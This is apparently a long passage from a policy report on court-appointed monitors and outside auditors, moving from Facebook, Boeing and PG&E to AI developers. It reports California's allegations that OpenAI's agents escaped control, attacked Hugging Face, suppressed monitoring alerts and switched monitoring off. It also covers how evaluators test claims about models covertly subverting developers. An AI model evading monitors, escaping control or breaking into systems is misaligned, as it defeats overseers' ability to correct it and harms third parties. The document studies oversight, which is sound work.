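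Businesses have long complained that monitors do work outside their assignment and bill for it. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division told its prosecutors to impose monitors only when the benefits outweigh the costs, and to cap their fees.

### What Facebook's assessor approved

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The settlement, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and obtain an outside assessment of it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as assessor, and the FTC had the right to reject the choice.

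Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a researcher's personality quiz. The quiz had collected most of the data by the end of 2014, and Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 covered the period in which Facebook found out and decided how to respond. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

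PwC based its conclusion on narrow evidence. Facebook's managers signed a statement that described the company's controls and asserted that they worked. PwC tested those controls and gave its opinion on the programme as the managers had described it. The published assessment is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot tell from it whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray criticised such assessments for relying so much on managers' assertions.

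The government's later complaint suggests what PwC's tests could have missed. It alleged that Facebook did not screen app developers before giving them access to users' data, relied on punishing abuses afterwards, and considered how much money a developer brought in when deciding how severely to punish it. An assessor who checked only that Facebook had rules for developers and some process for enforcing them would have found that it had both. To find any favouritism, the assessor would have had to sample cases and compare how Facebook treated large and small developers.

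### What changed in the 2019 order

Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which a federal judge approved in April 2020.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Facebook chose the assessor and the FTC could reject the choice | Facebook still chose and the FTC could still reject the choice, but the FTC could now remove the assessor too |
| Evidence | The assessor followed the profession's usual standards, and nothing barred reliance on managers' statements | The assessor had to gather facts, draw samples and run tests, and could not rely primarily on managers' statements |
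| Reporting | The FTC received the first report and could ask for later ones | The assessor also reported every quarter to a new privacy committee of independent directors |
| Incidents | No automatic notice | Within 30 days, Facebook had to send the FTC and the assessor a record of any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users |

The order also prohibited Facebook from misleading the assessor. In May 2023 the FTC disclosed that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. The FTC proposed further restrictions, which the company, by then renamed Meta, contested.

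The new rules on evidence probably contributed to the more critical report, but they were not the only difference. Any firm that took the job after Cambridge Analytica knew how bad PwC's clean opinion looked in hindsight, and the programme it had to examine was larger and newer. The way the assessor was selected explains little of the change, because Facebook made the choice both times.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the 2019 settlement. Chopra objected that it did not change the company's structure or financial incentives. An assessor can report that a company reviews each new product for privacy risks, as the order required, while the company still collects as much data as before. Slaughter's dismissal led to the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removing officials. Since that ruling, the President can dismiss the FTC's leaders at will,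 so the independence of Facebook's assessor now depends partly on whether the White House wants the order enforced.

### Why a judge rejected Boeing's monitor

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the 737 MAX, the aircraft involved in two fatal crashes. The Justice Department did not require a monitor. Instead, Boeing promised to improve its controls against fraud and report on its own progress for three years. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years.

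The department would have chosen this monitor after hearing Boeing's views, and Boeing could have struck one name from a list of six. The monitor would have reported to the department. Relatives of people who died in the crashes wanted the court to choose the monitor, since the department had already supervised Boeing for three years with poor results.

Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal district court in Fort Worth, rejected the plea agreement on 5 December 2024 for two reasons, both about the monitor. He objected to a clause on diversity in the monitor's selection, which he thought would make the parties consider race. He also held that the agreement marginalised the court, because the court would not choose the monitor and the monitor would not report to it. Boeing's probation did not require it to follow the monitor's recommendations. O'Connor thought that the government's own attempt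 to keep Boeing compliant had failed and that the public interest now required the court to step in.

In May 2025 the department made a different deal, agreeing not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. Boeing would hire an independent compliance consultant in place of the monitor. The department argued that the outcome of a trial was uncertain and that the agreement secured money and improvements immediately.

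O'Connor disagreed that this served the public interest, but in November 2025 he dismissed the case. A judge can reject a plea agreement of this kind outright, but prosecutors need only a limited form of consent from the court to drop a charge. His objection to the court's weak role therefore led to the court being left out entirely and Boeing hiring the outsider itself.

### Appointing an auditor without becoming one

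O'Connor wanted the court to appoint a monitor for Boeing, not to inspect the company's factories itself. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, by contrast, runs the inspections and signs the findings. A judge who appoints a monitor compares candidates, reads the monitor's reports and decides any dispute after hearing both sides. This takes much less technical knowledge than auditing does, and a judge can do it alongside other cases.

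It also avoids most of the constitutional trouble that serving judges face when they take on outside work. Courts have long appointed people to help enforce their orders, and enforcing an order is part of deciding a case. But a judge can do this only when there is an order to enforce. In 2012 the bank HSBC avoided prosecution over money laundering by paying $1.9 billion and accepting a monitor for five years. After a customer asked to see the monitor's report, Judge John Gleeson ordered that a redacted version be released. A federal appeals court reversed him in 2017, holding that he had no general power to supervise an agreement between prosecutors and a company, and that the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see.

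A judge with the power to punish a company and a competent monitor to inspect it can still fail to make it safe. The Californian utility PG&E began five years of probation in 2017, after a jury convicted it of pipeline safety offences. Judge William Alsup took an unusually close interest in the case. He demanded explanations for individual fires and pressed the company to clear trees from its power lines, but the monitor's inspectors found that it often failed to do so. In his final report, in 2022, Alsup counted at least 31 wildfires that PG&E had started while on probation, which killed 113 people. He called the company "a continuing menace to California". Nobody knows how PG&E would have behaved without him, and its old equipment and dry forests would have been dangerous under any judge.

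### What California alleges about OpenAI's monitoring

No court has yet imposed a monitor on an AI developer, but California has brought a case in which a court could. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit in San Francisco.

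In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office makes two legal claims against OpenAI: unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. The details below that come from the complaint are allegations, except for what OpenAI has itself disclosed.

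The state alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, but that the company removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state calls the attack entirely foreseeable. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. Whether the attack was foreseeable and whether the company's assurances were misleading are questions for the court.

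The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes Bonta's claim that the company's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them. As more recent evidence, he cites OpenAI's own report, in early October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If that is right, a monitor who relied on OpenAI's alert log would, like PwC, be testing controls as the company described them. The monitor would need a record that the agents could not alter.

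According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that the figure is higher than anything the company had disclosed publicly or that outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell which because, the state says, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

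### The orders the state wants

At the press conference announcing the suit, Bonta said he wanted a court to order OpenAI to stop violating the law, make its development and testing safe, and pay for its violations, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. California wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK.

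If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have treated each misleading communication as a violation, which is how Johnson & Johnson came to owe $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court order could still affect OpenAI more than the penalties would.

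None of these accounts of the state's demands mentions a monitor, but a judge could still impose one. The complaint's title includes "other equitable relief", and the unfair competition statute lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the unlawful practice, including appointing a receiver to take charge of property. An order to test models safely would also be difficult to enforce without someone who could see the tests, because the attorney general's lawyers would have no independent way to check a claim by OpenAI that it had isolated its test environments properly.

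OpenAI rejects the state's account. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found in their own systems. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), he denied that the company had stonewalled. He said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports and the framework for disclosing incidents that it has published since July. The *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* adds that the company is moving tests into more isolated environments.

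The objection that California singled out OpenAI has some force, because Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have entered. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A judge who ruled for the groups could put similar duties on all five developers. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do, so their case could fail before anyone examines a safety record.

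California's case has barely begun, and no court has ruled on any of the claims. Bonta publicised it again on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no new filing.

### Discovery, settlement and delay

The suit could open OpenAI's records even if it never leads to a monitor. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, the state could demand alert logs, minutes and staff messages, and a judge could penalise the company for holding them back. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this might produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling first. Companies also often persuade courts to keep technical documents secret, so the public might not see much of what the state's lawyers learn. Discovery might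 establish who knew what about the alert of 27 June, but it would not show how OpenAI's staff are handling more recent alerts.

A monitor could do that, since the job continues after the case ends. The main advantages over a voluntary evaluator are legal. A court can hold a company in contempt for shutting out its monitor, but a company that shuts out METR loses only some goodwill, unless its contract says otherwise. The court's order also specifies what the monitor should check, so the company cannot narrow the questions later, as OpenAI could when it agreed the scope of METR's investigation in July.

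Delay is a serious weakness of imposing outsiders after alleged wrongdoing. More than five years passed between the second 737 MAX crash and the agreement to give Boeing a monitor, and then no monitor came. Facebook learned about Cambridge Analytica in 2015, but the stricter assessments began only after April 2020. Developers release leading AI models every few months, so a monitor appointed in 2029 over the July attack would examine systems and staff that had little to do with it.

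Suits like California's may also make developers less candid. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, and the complaint against it included that number. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a vaguer register of incidents is safer. They might also advise the company to promise less, because California's claim depends partly on the gap between what OpenAI said about its safeguards and what it did. The state can answer that OpenAI made its own position worse by withholding the details. Both points could be true. Lawmakers could reduce the disincentive to be candid by setting lower penalties for incidents that a developer logs and reports promptly.

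If the court appointed a monitor for OpenAI, Boeing's and HSBC's cases suggest putting the terms in a court judgment, even if the two sides settle. The judge could then choose from candidates that both sides nominate, approve the fees and receive the reports directly. OpenAI could ask for redactions, and the judge would rule on them and publish the rest. The judge could also borrow the ban on relying primarily on managers' statements and the automatic notice of incidents from Facebook's second order, though its 30-day deadline for notice is far too long for AI agents that went from a second alert to a break-in within a week.

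PG&E's probation ended after five years, the legal maximum, although Alsup still considered the company dangerous. A civil injunction has no such maximum, so a California judge could keep the monitor in place until OpenAI had followed up every serious alert for, say, two years.

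## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

A California court may take years to decide whether OpenAI needs a monitor. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside evaluators by agreement, and the terms show how much scrutiny a developer will accept when no judge or regulator requires it. On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November.

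The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. The two sides argue about redactions because the details an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can also help a competitor. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

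### Anthropic's three levels of access

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The METR employees may not access customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, or details of model architecture.

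METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

How much this protects METR depends on which categories Anthropic may redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged material and architecture, which METR is also not supposed to see. If that list is complete, Anthropic should seldom have anything to redact. But UA.News may have confused the limits on access with the limits on publication, and METR's first published report under these terms will be better evidence.

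METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models.

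Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators are stricter than its lowest level. Anthropic wants them to have expertise and be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. Infobae adds two more conditions: sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, which excludes evaluators that need approval to publish.

Reuters also reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. This creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to grant it those rights and that must approve the review before anyone else can read it. It is reasonable to start cautiously with a new partner, but Anthropic could reduce the conflict by announcing in advance what an evaluator has to do to get more access and rights, such as handling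 confidential data securely for six months.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls a first phase. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each assessor gets the access its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with researchers, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

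Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample the monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have agreed only provisionally to a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself.

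Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

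Apollo's agreement is the closest match to METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| What is open | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
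| What is closed | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed assessment |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Researchers can explain context, but Apollo cannot freely publish what they tell it |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
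| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, which must state what Apollo could not assess |
| Money | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for tests |
| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw unless its contract with METR prevents this | The pilot ends, and OpenAI can decline to renew it |

OpenAI's terms are more generous in offering some assessors source code, which Anthropic might well withhold because code can reveal a model's architecture. But OpenAI's assessments cover much less of the company. The alert of 27 June came from a hacking evaluation, so METR could study OpenAI's largest training run thoroughly without seeing a similar alert. Apollo would be more likely to see one, because it will examine internal use and flagged behaviour, but it is due to publish two reports and has no stated duty to warn anyone in between.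 At Anthropic, METR can examine any incident it chooses, though with six people it will have to choose carefully.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

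There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees can be wrong or repeat rumours, and a company is easier to hold to account for a false statement if it has signed it. In many cases the rule would do little harm. If an engineer told Apollo that responders had seen an alert and let the run continue, Apollo could look for the alert and the decision in the logs and publish them without asking OpenAI to attest to anything.

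The rule does more harm when there is no written record. For example, pressure to finish a safety review early may exist only in conversations. To publish an employee's account of that pressure, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and the request could reveal who had spoken. METR's proposal for private interviews would help only if evaluators could also publish what they heard, perhaps by combining several accounts so that nobody could identify the speakers.

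OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October. Whatever the reason, some employees may connect the dismissals with Korbak's work as METR's contact in July and already be cautious about talking to outsiders. An evaluator could ask OpenAI to promise in writing that it will not punish anyone for talking to outsiders, and to tell the evaluator whenever it dismisses someone who has.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

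Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's September promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but worries that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger commitment. He adds that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

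He also praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still widen them. For now, an assessor has access only to what a particular evaluation needs, while an employee on OpenAI's risk team could presumably follow an alert from one project to another. OpenAI's intention to go further would be more credible if it published a date for the next phase and a list of what assessors could then access.

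### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI in the summer, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what evaluators can learn with that time. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to prepare for new dangers.

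According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on the project between 12 August and 29 October. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. In the July investigation, three people were on OpenAI's premises for six days.

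METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that from October 2025 onwards, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

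METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

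Some of the other evidence was weak. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Anthropic also gave METR code names for its unreleased models that differed from the ones it used internally, which could make it harder for an evaluator to match data about a model with other company documents.

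Outsiders still learned something from the project that many of them had not expected. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, but he notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed much.

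### Most of the best evidence was missing

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and under its transparency policy it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public version includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

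METR also admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A second evaluator who read the same documents might have reached a different figure, and nobody outside can test this.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

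That argument is plausible, and it is convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could have given the full report to a non-competitor to show that it was not only protecting itself. A government institute, for example, could read all 100 pages, say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, and keep the details secret.

Critics should be careful about using the November report to judge Anthropic's October agreement with METR. McCandlish says the project began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from them. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November report, whereas its agreement with the embedded team limits redactions to narrow categories.

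METR had less time and less access in the July investigation, but it could publish more of what mattered, even though OpenAI had the same right to remove non-public information. Two cases are not enough to prove that companies allow deeper access only when they can hide more of the results. The difference in subject may explain why METR could publish more in July. An account of how agents broke into another company gives competitors little commercial help, while an account of how to speed up research could help them a great deal. If so, auditors of safety incidents should be able to publish more of their evidence than METR could in November.

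### Comparing Anthropic's public and private reports

On the same day, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It was closer to an audit because it checked something Anthropic had told the public. The review draws on both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

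An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic's public sentence was literally true would therefore have passed it. METR asked whether it gave readers an accurate impression, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

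METR could find this difference because Anthropic gave it the private report, though no law required Anthropic to do so. Testing the finished model could not have revealed the difference. An audit law could require developers to give the auditor the unredacted version of every safety report they publish. This would take little extra work, since developers have already written those versions.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

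In a September essay, Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its access. The lack of independence is the most serious problem. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks the same standard might require METR to withdraw.

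Gyges also questions METR's funding. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that free tokens worth a great deal of money are hard to reconcile with independence. METR is also linked to Anthropic less directly, through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. According to Gyges, METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but concedes that there is no proof.

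These ties would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt METR's independence, and Gyges can make that point without showing that they changed any finding. METR's published work is some evidence that they did not. In May METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report and decided that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. In November it again criticised how the company had informed the public.

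METR's main finding in November is weaker evidence of its independence. Amodei had already warned that AI was speeding up AI research, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Some investors may have been pleased to read that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. METR would show its independence more clearly by reporting a serious failure that Anthropic had not disclosed and did not want to admit.

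Gyges puts METR's whole staff at about 35 people, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also thinks six people are too few and expects the team to use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. He would judge the arrangement by whether the team grows as the models become more capable. In the same article, John Strand, who owns a security testing company, welcomes the arrangement because companies rarely volunteer for this kind of oversight.

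Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and they address part of the criticism. The company gave up its veto over publication, and Infobae reports that METR's team works under enforceable agreements. The terms don't address the social ties. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do that without anyone's permission, and it could also keep staff with close friends or partners at Anthropic off the Anthropic team.

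### Leicht's case against using officials

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that organisations like METR are better suited to the work than government officials. He made the argument shortly before Amodei's and Altman's pledges, and he wants the government to secure the evaluators' access so that it does not depend on the companies' goodwill. He gives four reasons:

- The American government lacks the necessary talent, and its own AI centre, CAISI, is caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department.
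- Several departments are competing to control AI policy. Outside evaluators could work for whichever one wins, while experts inside a losing department might be wasted.
- Evaluators already know the developers' staff and their habits. If officials joined a company's chat channel, Leicht expects that it would go quiet.
- Placing officials inside private companies every day would be too intrusive, and would resemble what the Chinese Communist Party does.

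The first reason applies more to the United States than to governments in general. Britain's AI Security Institute has, by its own 2025 figure, about three times as many technical staff as METR has employees, so a government can recruit such people if it pays for them. The fourth reason is also weaker than it looks, because American officials already work every day inside large banks and nuclear plants without controlling either industry.

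The third reason is harder to assess because it rests on the same social ties that Gyges sees as a reason to disbelieve what METR reports. Leicht sees those ties as a way of learning what is going on. Both can be right, since an evaluator with friends at a company may hear about a problem sooner but describe it more gently. It would be sensible for people with good contacts to gather the evidence and for others with no ties to the company to check the conclusions before publication.

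Leicht accepts that evaluators could be captured, but he thinks the danger is greatest while developers can choose whether to let them in. He argues that evaluators could be more critical if the government required the evaluations. He would also rotate evaluators and support more organisations. He thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job, Apollo is making progress, and the others are still far from it. He concedes that some social capture would remain and that the government would need its own experts to oversee the evaluators. This weakens his first reason, because a government that cannot recruit people to audit developers may also struggle to recruit people to supervise the auditors.

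He openly doubted that Congress would act in time, so he proposed that the White House tell developers to admit evaluators and that it phone the developers when something went wrong. This could work within days, faster than any law. It is also the weakest part of his plan, because the evaluators would depend on the President's interest in their findings, and a President who wanted American developers to move faster might prefer not to call.

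### Cotra's doubt about auditing now

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to concentrate on verifying what developers claim about safety. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor would have hardly any standard to check compliance against.

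She thinks that outside investigators should first produce more evidence by forming hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them. They should also publish as much of that evidence as they can. Developers rarely share details with competitors in private, so publication is the main way they learn what works elsewhere. It also lets independent scientists help set standards and everyone judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Readers would still have to trust METR's honesty, but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

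Cotra considers METR's report on the Hugging Face attack a reasonable success by this measure. Although METR did not publish its prompts or code, it described its methods, and she believes a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR, which employs Cotra, did much worse with its November report, published six weeks after her essay. Outsiders could not examine that report's important finding for themselves. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR itself concedes that it did not achieve "evidence transparency".

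McCandlish's defence of the redactions also responds to Cotra, who treats publication as a way to make every developer safer. He warns that publishing some evidence would mainly help developers move faster, a risk she gives little attention, though she accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. They disagree about who should decide which evidence carries that risk, a decision Anthropic made alone in November.

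Five days after Cotra's essay, Apollo Research proposed a different approach, testing specific safety claims and publishing the results, as it will do at OpenAI. The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is specific enough that one recorded attempt would disprove it. Proving it would be much harder, since Apollo would have to be confident that the monitors had caught every attempt and that no agent had tampered with the records. The claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert is even harder to prove, and Cotra's doubts about the science seem justified there.

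Her objection applies less to a more ordinary audit. An auditor does not need a theory of how AI might escape human control to find out whether someone investigated an alert, how long that took and who approved the decision to continue. Developers could give auditors those records now, while researchers work out whether the safeguards would hold against a more capable model. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Evaluators could check this by recording what the developer did about each serious finding and publishing the list.

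## Who chooses and pays a private auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the AI audit laws

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and don't have to keep them. A law could leave that choice with the companies or give it to somebody else. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared auditors hired by factories with auditors assigned by the researchers.

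### Pollution audits before the experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

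On paper, the scheme had many of the safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified each audit team and reviewed its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

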